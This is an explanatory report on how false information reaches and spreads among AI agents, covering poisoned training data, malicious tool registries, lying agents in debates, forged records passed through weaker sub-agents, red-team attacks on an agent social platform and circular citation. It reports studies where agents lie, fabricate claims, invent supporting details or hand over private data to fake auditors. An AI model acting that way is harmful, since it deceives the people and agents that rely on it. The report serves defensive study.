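Carlini and colleagues note that attackers also routinely buy expired domains to exploit the trust people still place in the names. If a certifier of food packaging closed and let its domain lapse, a new owner could publish false certificates at an address that trade directories still recommend. An agent that checked the certifier's own site, which is normally the right thing to do, would get a false answer.

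### Registries of tools and skills

Agents or their users get tools and skills from catalogues called registries. A skill is a package of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with code. Many developers who publish in open registries are strangers to the people who install their work. One tool can reach many agents because the Model Context Protocol lets it work with products from different companies. Truong-Le and colleagues classed 51 of their 284 attacks as supply-chain attacks, which work through a component the victim relies on.

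A tool can return false information, though security teams mostly worry that it will run malicious code or steal data. Suppose many bakeries use a tool that looks up food-safety certificates, and supplier A pays the tool's owner to list its invalid certificate as valid. Ten agents running on ten different models would all get the same wrong answer, and they would probably accept it, since models gave tools more weight than users in Kawada and Kellis's experiment. A skill could mislead agents without stating anything false. For example, a purchasing skill might include an instruction to accept whatever certificate a supplier shows on its own website.

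Checking a tool when its developer first publishes it isn't enough, because the developer can change it later or sell it to somebody else. The image collections had the same weakness, because the material could change between one person inspecting it and another downloading it. Carlini and colleagues cite a case from ordinary software, in which attackers took over expired domains to serve malware through JavaScript libraries, ready-made code that other websites load.

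A registry can detect altered files by storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Users' software computes the code again after downloading and rejects the file if the codes don't match. This wouldn't help the bakeries if the certificate tool gets its answers from its owner's server, because the owner could change the data there without changing the file, and the hash would still match.

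### One repair for everyone

Shared foundations also help defenders, because a single repair can reach everyone who depends on them. After Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the image collections about the expired domains, six of the collections added hashes. The team also added a hash check to the program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had logged. If everyone had used different software, the team would have had to persuade each user separately. Similarly, a developer who corrects a base model can deliver the correction to every product that adopts the new version.

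These repairs can discard usable data. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other online images had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, but a strict check would discard them all. Developers also have to adopt the repairs, and three large collections released after the team first published its warning did not include hashes.

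For Wikipedia, the team suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. It estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. The delay would protect future snapshots, but false edits would remain in old snapshots that developers had already downloaded, and might persist in models trained on them.

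Developers also have to find a falsehood before they can repair it. Standard benchmarks did not detect the medical misinformation, and a search for the number 183 would have missed most of the false bushfire accounts. Developers often use one model to grade another because it is cheaper than asking experts. But Kim and colleagues found that these graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

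## How an error spreads inside a team of agents

When several agents work on one task, one agent's mistake can mislead the others, or they can catch it. Which happens depends largely on how the team divides the work. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and settle on one. If the bakery has three agents debate whether supplier A's certificate is valid, each can look it up. In delegation, an orchestrator works from its sub-agents' reports, so if it sends one sub-agent to look up the certificate, it may know only what that sub-agent writes back.

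### Outvoting a misinformed agent

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which no agent tries to deceive, but some have read false information. For each of 1,142 questions about common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge, they had Llama 3.3 70B write a false statement that pointed to a wrong answer. The model then rewrote each statement in eight styles, such as rumour, satire and propaganda, producing 10,278 passages in all. The researchers tested three open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

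A single agent's accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points when it read a relevant false passage, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant passages and filler text usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. The style of the false passage made little difference.

A majority vote limits this damage even if the agents never talk to each other. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time if it hasn't read the false passage and 40% of the time if it has, and that the agents make their mistakes independently. With one misinformed agent out of three, the majority is right if both of the other agents are right, or if only one of them is right and the misinformed agent is right too:

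$$0.8^2 + (2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2) \times 0.4 = 0.64 + 0.128 = 0.768$$

| Misinformed agents | Average accuracy of the three agents | Accuracy of their majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 40% | 35.2% |

When one of three agents is misinformed, their vote is right almost as often as a single agent that never saw the passage, because the other two usually outvote the misinformed one (dilution). A developer who watched three agents debate and reach the right answer might credit the discussion, even though a vote without discussion would have done as well.

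To separate the two effects, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three agents that did not talk to each other. Each vote included as many misinformed agents, those that had read the false passage, as the debate did. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. With two or three, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points, though with Llama 3.3 it did about 7 points worse on the common-sense questions. When all three agents had read the passage, debates still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. Debates used about ten times as many tokens as votes.

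These results probably overstate the harm from an average piece of misinformation, because the debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading. On questions with two possible answers, the excluded passages did a seventh to a third as much harm to a single agent.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect across six ways of organising a team, including voting, debate and a chain of command. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when every agent received the same false information, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did. Having other agents on the team therefore offers little protection if they all rely on the same poisoned source.

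### What the discussion changes

Debate can correct a misinformed agent, but it also spreads that agent's mistake. Becker and colleagues ran debates about moral questions among three agents, one of which was misinformed. From the first turn to the third, the share of misinformed agents that held the wrong answer fell from 53–64%, depending on the model, to 31–47%. Among the other agents, the share rose from 16% to 26–31%. The average across all three agents stayed at roughly 30%.

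*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. It models agents that update their beliefs on one another's answers, and proves that under its assumptions an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average from one round to the next:

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$. If that is right, voting does most of the useful work. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) points out that the result depends on a symmetry condition, in which each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. It also describes a competing model in which debate can beat a vote.

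In the voting example, discussion can change how often the group is right even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose discussion always brings the three agents to agreement. With one misinformed agent, the group would be right 66.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a vote without discussion. With three misinformed agents, it would be right 40% of the time, compared with 35.2%. Agreement would therefore make a mostly right group less accurate and a mostly wrong group more accurate.

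That fits the direction of most of Becker and colleagues' results, but it can't explain the largest gain. The 24-point improvement came when all three agents had read the false passage, where evening out their beliefs could add at most about 10 points, so the agents must also have corrected some of their mistakes.

The mistake spread mainly because misinformed agents disagreed with the others so often, not because they were especially persuasive. An agent that disagreed with a misinformed agent was no more likely to switch to its answer than to switch to the answer of a dissenting agent that had never seen the passage.

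Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Speaking last gives an agent even more influence if the group takes the last speaker's answer as its consensus. Voting beat this last-speaker rule on the moral questions for every model when one agent was misinformed, but with three, the last-speaker rule did as well or better, by up to 9 points. A developer who doesn't know how many agents will be misinformed can't be sure which rule is safer.

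### When no agent knows the whole answer

Dilution works only if the other agents can answer the question without the misinformed one. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which no agent could answer alone. Each of its 120 puzzles is about an object that people move from place to place. Each of five agents sees only some of the moves, but together they can work out where the object ends up.

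In one puzzle, a turnip ends up in a green pantry, and two of the five agents, Hannah and Lucas, saw the last move. All five report what they saw, discuss it for three rounds and say where they think the turnip is. In the second version of the test, Hannah lies and says somebody later moved the turnip back to a green bottle.

The researchers ran the puzzles with teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5. They counted the votes of the four agents other than the one in Hannah's role. When every agent was honest, a majority of those four found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one agent lied, this fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, the majority chose the liar's location, and in the rest the agents reached no answer. Grok 4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied, so skill at combining evidence did not protect it.

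By the last round, 70.7% of statements from the three agents that had not seen the final move endorsed the false account, and 25.4% endorsed the true one. Their reasoning may have been reasonable, because Hannah's story doesn't contradict Lucas's. Lucas could have seen the turnip go into the pantry and missed a later move. Invented moves like the one in Hannah's story appeared in 40 of the 120 puzzles and did more damage than the other two kinds of lie, which misrepresented when an agent had seen or heard something.

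About 85% of the final gap between honest teams and teams with a liar was already there once the agents had read each other's accounts, before any discussion. Discussion then strengthened whichever account was ahead. It raised the share of correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points in honest teams and the share of false majorities by 15.8 points in teams with a liar.

A lie can keep misleading a team after the agent that told it has left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the agent in Hannah's role left before the discussion. When it left no account of what it had seen, the other four still found the right place in 93 of 120 runs, so they had enough evidence without it. When it left the false account behind, they succeeded in only 37. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents' acceptance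 of invented claims barely fell after the agent promoting them had left.

Becker and colleagues seem to disagree with Yan and colleagues about whether truth or falsehood spreads more easily. On Becker's common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did only 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. In Yan's turnip puzzles, the false account usually won.

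The most likely reason is that an agent can judge a common-sense answer for itself, but it can't work out where a turnip is if it didn't see the last move. The lying agent also kept arguing for its story, whereas Becker and colleagues' misinformed agents were free to change their answers. The bakery's certificate question is more like the turnip puzzle if only one agent can see the certifier's register.

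### Delegating to a weaker agent

An orchestrator can be in the same position as the agents that didn't see the turnip move. Developers often run the orchestrator on an expensive model and have sub-agents on cheaper models do the reading. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this arrangement in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

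The agents answered questions about 180 invented facts using a folder of files. The folder always contained the true record and one or more forged ones. Most forgeries had two warning signs. They were dated earlier than the record they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The orchestrator either read the folder itself or had to rely on a sub-agent. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

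The table shows how many of the 180 facts each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery. A dash means Wang and Mannby did not run that test.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Weak model reads alone | Strong model relies on weak one | Strong model relies on equally strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, five forged records of mixed types | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, a senior archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
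| Claude Code, a correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, a correction notice without warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, a senior archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged records of mixed types | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, a correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, a correction notice without warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, several later sources repeating the false claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |

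In the most striking case, Claude Opus 5 got 1 fact wrong when it read the files itself, 75 when Haiku read them for it, and none when another copy of Opus 5 did. The problem in these tests was therefore the weaker reader, not delegation alone.

Strong orchestrators that searched the files themselves avoided such mistakes with only some of the forgeries, although the abstract says they made almost none. GPT-5.6 Sol, reading alone, accepted the correction notice for 172 of the 180 facts, so delegation could hardly make things worse. Without the warning signs, both strong models accepted nearly every correction notice. This is hard to call careless, since real archives do issue corrections and these files contained nothing that would help a careful reader spot the forgeries.

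The paper's title also overstates the result. Haiku alone got 136 facts wrong with the five forged records, but the combined system got 75 wrong, so the system was safer than its weakest agent. The experiment forced the orchestrator to delegate, by removing its file tools in Claude Code and by instructing it to delegate in Codex. In ordinary use, an orchestrator might open the file itself. The attack did not work in a code repository, where checking the original took a single search.

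### What a summary leaves out

Wang and Mannby could read the sub-agents' reports in Claude Code, which gives some idea of what went wrong. When Opus 5 read the five forged records itself, it pointed out their missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. A warning in the report helped, but much less than having Opus read the records itself. Opus gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left the warning out (64%) and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%).

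Missing warnings can't be the whole explanation. Haiku's reports on the archivist's note also usually left out the warning signs, but that omission didn't significantly change how often Opus was wrong. Opus may also have checked less when it delegated. With the five forged records, it averaged 3.2 rounds of tool use when Haiku did the reading and 6.3 when it read the files itself.

In a separate simulated test, an attacker persuaded a worker agent of a false answer, and the worker reported it to an aggregator that saw neither the attack nor the original record. Five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. They had only the worker's report to go on, so this result is weak evidence about their judgement. When Wang and Mannby also gave them the original record, the aggregators made no mistakes in 780 trials.

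Models also accept a report more often from a sub-agent than from a peer. In one comparison, orchestrators accepted a false report 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and 46% of the time when the same text arrived as a peer's message.

Teams of research agents lose track of where claims came from even without an attacker. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems that write long reports with citations. They checked sentences from each agent against what that agent had read, and traced unsupported sentences in the final reports back to the agent that introduced the problem.

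Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single pages had a problem, compared with 62% of sentences in summaries that combined several pages and 71% of sentences in the researcher agents' notes. The orchestrator made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researchers, but 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the orchestrator. About 70% of its errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were claims its material did not support. A sentence with a missing citation may still be true, but the user can't easily check it.

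In one case, a search agent invented a claim and two later agents repeated it accurately. Both would pass a test that only compared each agent's output with its input. The tracing method's verdicts matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

A false claim can also become harder to spot as agents build on it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, altered 346 figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the fourth approves the report as well reasoned. Without access to the sources, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Newer models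 might do better than the GPT-4o-mini agents in this chain, but they too would struggle to spot a plausible wrong figure without the accounts.

Often one agent makes the original mistake and a different agent visibly fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the error and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and then an agent acted on it.

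### Warnings and verifiers

Becker and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to every agent's instructions that extra information might be unreliable and that agents should check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy for eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, by up to 18 points under voting. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped less often, because the other two usually outvoted that agent anyway.

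The warning did not significantly lower scores when the passage was true or absent. The changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, but each comparison covered fewer than 200 questions, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The instruction is best suited to questions that a model can partly answer from memory, and an agent can't know from memory whether a small packaging firm's certificate has lapsed.

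Adding a verifier agent to the same debates never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 to 8 points for two of the three models. The verifier listed unsupported claims just before the vote, but it had no source to consult, and the other agents had already given their answers.

Yan and colleagues got a better result by adding three observers that joined the discussion without having seen any of the moves. The observers cut false majorities by 90%, but correct majorities also fell. In effect, the group gave no answer where it would have given a wrong one. That would be an improvement if the bakery's agents were about to place an order, but the bakery still wouldn't know whether the certificate was valid.

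Verifiers worked much better for Wang and Mannby. In a test where the system was wrong in 15 of 40 runs, a verifier that made the sub-agent quote the original record reduced the number to 3. A sceptical verifier, told only that the files might be unreliable, reduced it to 1. The test is too small to show which verifier is better. Both probably benefited from having the true record in the same folder, where an agent with doubts could find it. The test also doesn't show whether the sceptical verifier would accept a genuine correction.

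Another way to preserve the evidence is to pass on the original text instead of a summary. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the snippets in place of the researchers' notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no significant change in report quality. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The gains are uncertain because each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points.

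Singh and Pawar argue that the timing of a check matters most. In their test, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report without any checks, 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% with checks after each agent. But the comparison was uneven, because the end check could only flag an error, while the earlier checks could also send a correction to the next agent. The checks compared figures with reference values and source extracts, so a team would need to keep its source documents to do the same. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it with the correct one.

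## How errors spread between agents and back onto the web

Agents that work for different people now interact on shared platforms, such as marketplaces, forums and Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents. When agents debate or delegate inside a team, one developer can usually read all the messages and change the rules. On a shared platform, an agent may pick up a claim from a stranger's agent without either owner noticing. Agents also publish on the web, where other agents can find and cite their work.

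### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, $R$, the average number of people that one infected person infects. A false claim among agents has a similar number:

$$R = \text{agents reached} \times \text{chance that each adopts the claim}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each agent that adopts a claim passes it to 10 others. If each of those has a 0.15 chance of adopting it, each adopter produces 1.5 new ones on average ($R$ = 1.5), and the tenth generation has about 58. If the chance is 0.08, $R$ is 0.8 and the claim dies out after about five adopters on average, counting the first. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same threshold in terms of contacts. If $p$ is the chance of adoption, an idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than $1/p$ others, which means at least 7 contacts at 0.15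 and at least 13 at 0.08.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares this arithmetic with the behaviour of six copies of Grok 4.3. A planted false claim gained an average of 0.67 new adopters when the first agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which is one third of the neighbours each time. The design fixed that fraction, because each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and another for its neighbour's report, and always followed the higher one. The neighbour's score was higher for two of the six agents. The experiment therefore confirms that more contacts produce more adopters, but it doesn't measure how gullible agents are. Niu and colleagues also prove that adding contacts doesn't raise $R$ if an agent has to divide a fixed amount of communication among them.

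The epidemic model leaves out a lot. In simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading, and growth stopped as unreached agents ran out. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) points out that the simplest epidemic model predicts near-universal exposure whenever $R$ is above 1, while real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. Agents may also become more likely to adopt a claim as it spreads, since language models are more likely to accept something they have read several times. Claims can also change as they spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some ideas kept spreading at the same rate while losing most of their original content.

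### An accusation on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in a forum, sent private messages and traded goods. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class, and had weeks of conversation history. They voted on each other's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

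In one test, an attacker got an agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and add made-up support. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented details to support the warning, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

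The agent that had posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, and the other agents could read the thread before adding to it, so the comments weren't the independent testimony of 42 witnesses that they appeared to be. Microsoft Research doesn't say how many of the invented details came from agents that the attacker had nudged. The test is good evidence that a pile-on can happen, but not that agents will start one without help.

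In another test, the attacker registered three fake agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same victim about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Some agents refused, one of them on the ground that "a chorus is not a credential", but many accepted the messages as independent confirmation and handed over private information. An agent that only counts sources makes the same mistake with copied web pages. The agents in this test did try to check, but the attacker had chosen whom they would ask. To verify the audit, they needed to ask someone the fake auditors hadn't named, such as the platform's operator.

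A separate test showed that a message containing a request to forward it could spread through a small group of agents without further help from the attacker. Resistance to attacks also spread. One agent's post about protecting privacy became popular, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. All of these are single cases with no comparison runs, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed.

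### Shared false beliefs

In a study published in October 2026, Yu and colleagues, cited earlier for their finding that false beliefs outlast their source, measured how often false claims spread between agents. They wrote 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a seventh member of the pop group IVE, ranging from highly plausible to impossible. In each trial, one agent (the fabricator) promoted a claim to five honest agents over ten rounds. In every round, each agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbours' messages and its own notes, and said whether it accepted the claim. The fabricator and any honest agent that accepted the claim each published a supporting article every round.

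In the main test, the fabricator ran on the same model as the honest agents. A smaller test used 100 of the claims and made Qwen3-8B, a small model, the fabricator in every group. The table shows the share of honest agents that accepted the claim when all agents could message each other.

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | After ten rounds, fabricator on the same model | After ten rounds, fabricator on Qwen3-8B |
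|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |

A model's answer when asked alone doesn't reliably predict what it will accept in a network. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 resisted the weaker fabricator better than the stronger one, perhaps because its articles were less convincing.

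Most of the influence came through search. When Qwen3-8B agents could only search, they accepted 85.0% of claims, slightly more than with search, conversation and memory together (84.4%). With conversation alone, they accepted 27.5%. The simulated web was an extreme data void because its original pages never mentioned the invented thing, so every page about it came from the fabricator or from an agent that had accepted the claim.

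The beliefs probably survived the fabricator's departure because its articles and the agents' notes were still there. Of the measures the researchers tried, corrections worked best, although none removed the belief completely:

| Measure (Qwen3-8B) | Honest agents accepting at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge evidence independently | 79.7% |
| "Official source" label on the original pages | 83.4% |
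| Article refuting the claim, added to the web | 57.1% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | 27.8% |

The labels had little chance of working, since the labelled pages didn't mention the claim. The reminder had only a small effect, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas. That warning described a recognisable kind of message, while an article about a new product looks like any other article. The notice was the most effective measure, but the platform first has to know that the claim is false. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether agents would believe a false notice just as readily.

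The beliefs affected later tasks. When the researchers asked agents for three recommendations in the relevant category, such as members of IVE to follow, between 13% and 76% of the answers included the invented one. The rate depended on the model and on whether the agent searched again.

These rates can't predict what will happen on a real platform. The experiment put the same claim to every agent ten times and used the claim as the search query, while an ordinary agent might never look it up. The real web would often contain pages that contradict the claim, and real agents don't have to publish an article about every claim they accept. Simulations are even weaker evidence about people. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether AI agents reproduce the social factors that make people believe and share misinformation.

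### Circular citation

An agent that at first doubts a false claim can accept it once other agents start publishing articles about it. In one trial, the claim was that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. In the first round, a GPT-5.5 agent found one article about it, written by the fabricator, and answered that it was uncertain because there was too little independent evidence. In the second round, its search returned one article by the fabricator and two by agents that had accepted the claim. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

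In circular citation, pages support one another but their evidence leads back to a single source. The bakery's agent could start this on the open web by posting a supplier comparison that lists supplier A as certified "according to its own website". Suppose a trade blog's agent summarises the comparison without those words, and a directory's agent then cites the blog. When the bakery's agent next checks the certificate, it finds both pages, and they seem to confirm its notes. Following the directory's link wouldn't expose the problem, because it leads to the blog, which also looks like a source. Comparing the wording probably wouldn't either, since software that matched lightly edited reprints failed on AI rewrites.

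This loop probably has more effect on cautious agents. Yu and colleagues also ran trials in which honest agents never published, and acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%. But they used Qwen3-8B, which usually accepted the claim after seeing the fabricator's articles alone. An agent that waits for a second source, as the GPT-5.5 agent did, is more vulnerable because the loop can produce that source.

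In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles about 12 facts, using a packet with three false reports for each true one. In one version, two of the 12 items each model received were articles from the previous round, while in the other, original reports took their place. After five rounds, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when earlier articles were included and in 85 when they weren't. However, only 14 articles endorsed the claim when earlier articles were included, compared with 22 when they weren't.

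The returning articles presented claims as what others had said, not as fact. An article might state that most posts placed a NASA briefing in Houston and some in Washington, without settling which was right. This careful-sounding wording still passes the false location on to the next writer. The increase is weak evidence, because one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven extra articles. Liu also removed the false detail from some returning articles, but this made little difference because the original reports still contained it.

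### What repeated rewriting removes

A claim can also change each time an agent rewrites it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and tried to answer the questions from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, with each rewrite losing on average roughly 6% of those remaining. The experiment doesn't show whether wrong answers arose because a rewrite changed the fact or because it left the fact out. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model by now.

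In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a similar test with Gemini 3 Flash. They passed a 195-word article about library renovations through 100 steps, asking the model each time to share the important parts with the next agent. Of 26 details, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages and hedges usually disappeared within a few steps. The text shrank to about 50 words, so the main change was omission, which is roughly what the model had been asked to do.

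A statement can still mislead when it loses its hedges. The original article quoted a councilman's view that the budget was likely to increase, and a reader who sees only the budget figure will take it as settled. In another test, cautious texts became more assertive along the chain and extreme ones became milder, until all of them expressed moderate confidence regardless of the evidence. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

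*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites of news agency reports left out more than twice as many of the named people, places and organisations as journalists' versions did, which makes copying harder to trace.

Outright invention seems less common. *CHASE* (2026) checked 3,472 AI rewrites made to improve search ranking, and 93.0% passed every test. Only 3.4% added unsupported facts, and the pass rate rose over successive rounds. But if each rewrite had an independent 3.4% chance of adding an unsupported fact, about a quarter of texts would contain one after eight rewrites. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) likewise found that small changes accumulate and that longer chains often distort text more.

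### An encyclopedia written by AI

Other AI products cite Grokipedia, a large collection of AI-written pages that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. According to Techdirt, it started with Wikipedia's articles and used Musk's model, Grok, to generate more. Researchers in Dublin compared nearly 18,000 Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. Trinity College Dublin reports that many were very similar, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. An agent that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may therefore be relying on a single source.

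Grokipedia is still a minor source. Storyboard18 reports that it accounted for an estimated 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations in early 2026. Google's, Microsoft's and Perplexity's products had also begun to cite it, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gives later figures from the marketing-software company Ahrefs of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. But relative to its traffic, Grokipedia gets about 23 times as many AI citations as Wikipedia. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* reports that Wikipedia has 70 times as many citations and 1,615 times as much traffic.

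The overall share is also a poor guide to particular subjects. Stan Ventures reports that when The Guardian tested ChatGPT, it cited Grokipedia on less prominent topics but not on the attack on the US Capitol or the history of AIDS, which fits the pattern of data voids. One answer repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be inaccurate.

Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details that Wikipedia could learn from. However, its errors can last a long time. The publication Lawfare found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026, and some requests to add SpaceX's stock market listing had been waiting since June. While reviews were stopped, a chatbot could cite an error that a reader had already reported. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять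 статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that reviews have since resumed.

### How much of the new web AI writes

Estimates of the AI-written share of new pages depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing company Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. The detector classed about half of the newest articles as mostly AI-written, and growth in that share had slowed by late 2024. Ahrefs examined 900,000 pages it first found in April 2025. About 74% contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written.

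Both figures are more than a year old, and both rely on detectors that make mistakes. The growth of AI content farms during 2026 gives no reason to think the share has fallen. Neither figure measures how much of the AI-generated content is false or how much of it agents read. A new page that no search engine ranks can't mislead an agent that depends on search, but it may still end up in a training set.

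### Model collapse

Training on AI-written text can damage a model even if none of the text is false. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate replacement text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models lost rare information first, and then their output became narrower and less like the original text, a process the researchers named "model collapse". By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

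Rare information disappears partly by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 documents, and a model trained on them writes 1,000 new ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the fact. The chance that none does is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A model trained only on the new documents then cannot learn the fact. If every generation repeats the process, the fact has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations. In the spreading model, the fact has an $R$ of exactly 1. Each mention produces one new mention on average, but eventually, by chance, a generation contains none.

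Real developers don't throw away their old data, and keeping it changes the result. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new text to everything that came before. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulated, the error never exceeded $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times its first-generation value. Accumulation also prevented collapse in the paper's experiments on language, image and molecule models.

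Later work has qualified that reassurance. A developer with a limited budget can't train on an ever-growing collection, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let the data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved for simpler prediction models that if even a small fixed share of the data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops helping. The two sides disagree partly because one uses "collapse" to mean that errors grow without limit, while the other uses it to mean that models stop improving, which can happen even when errors stay limited.

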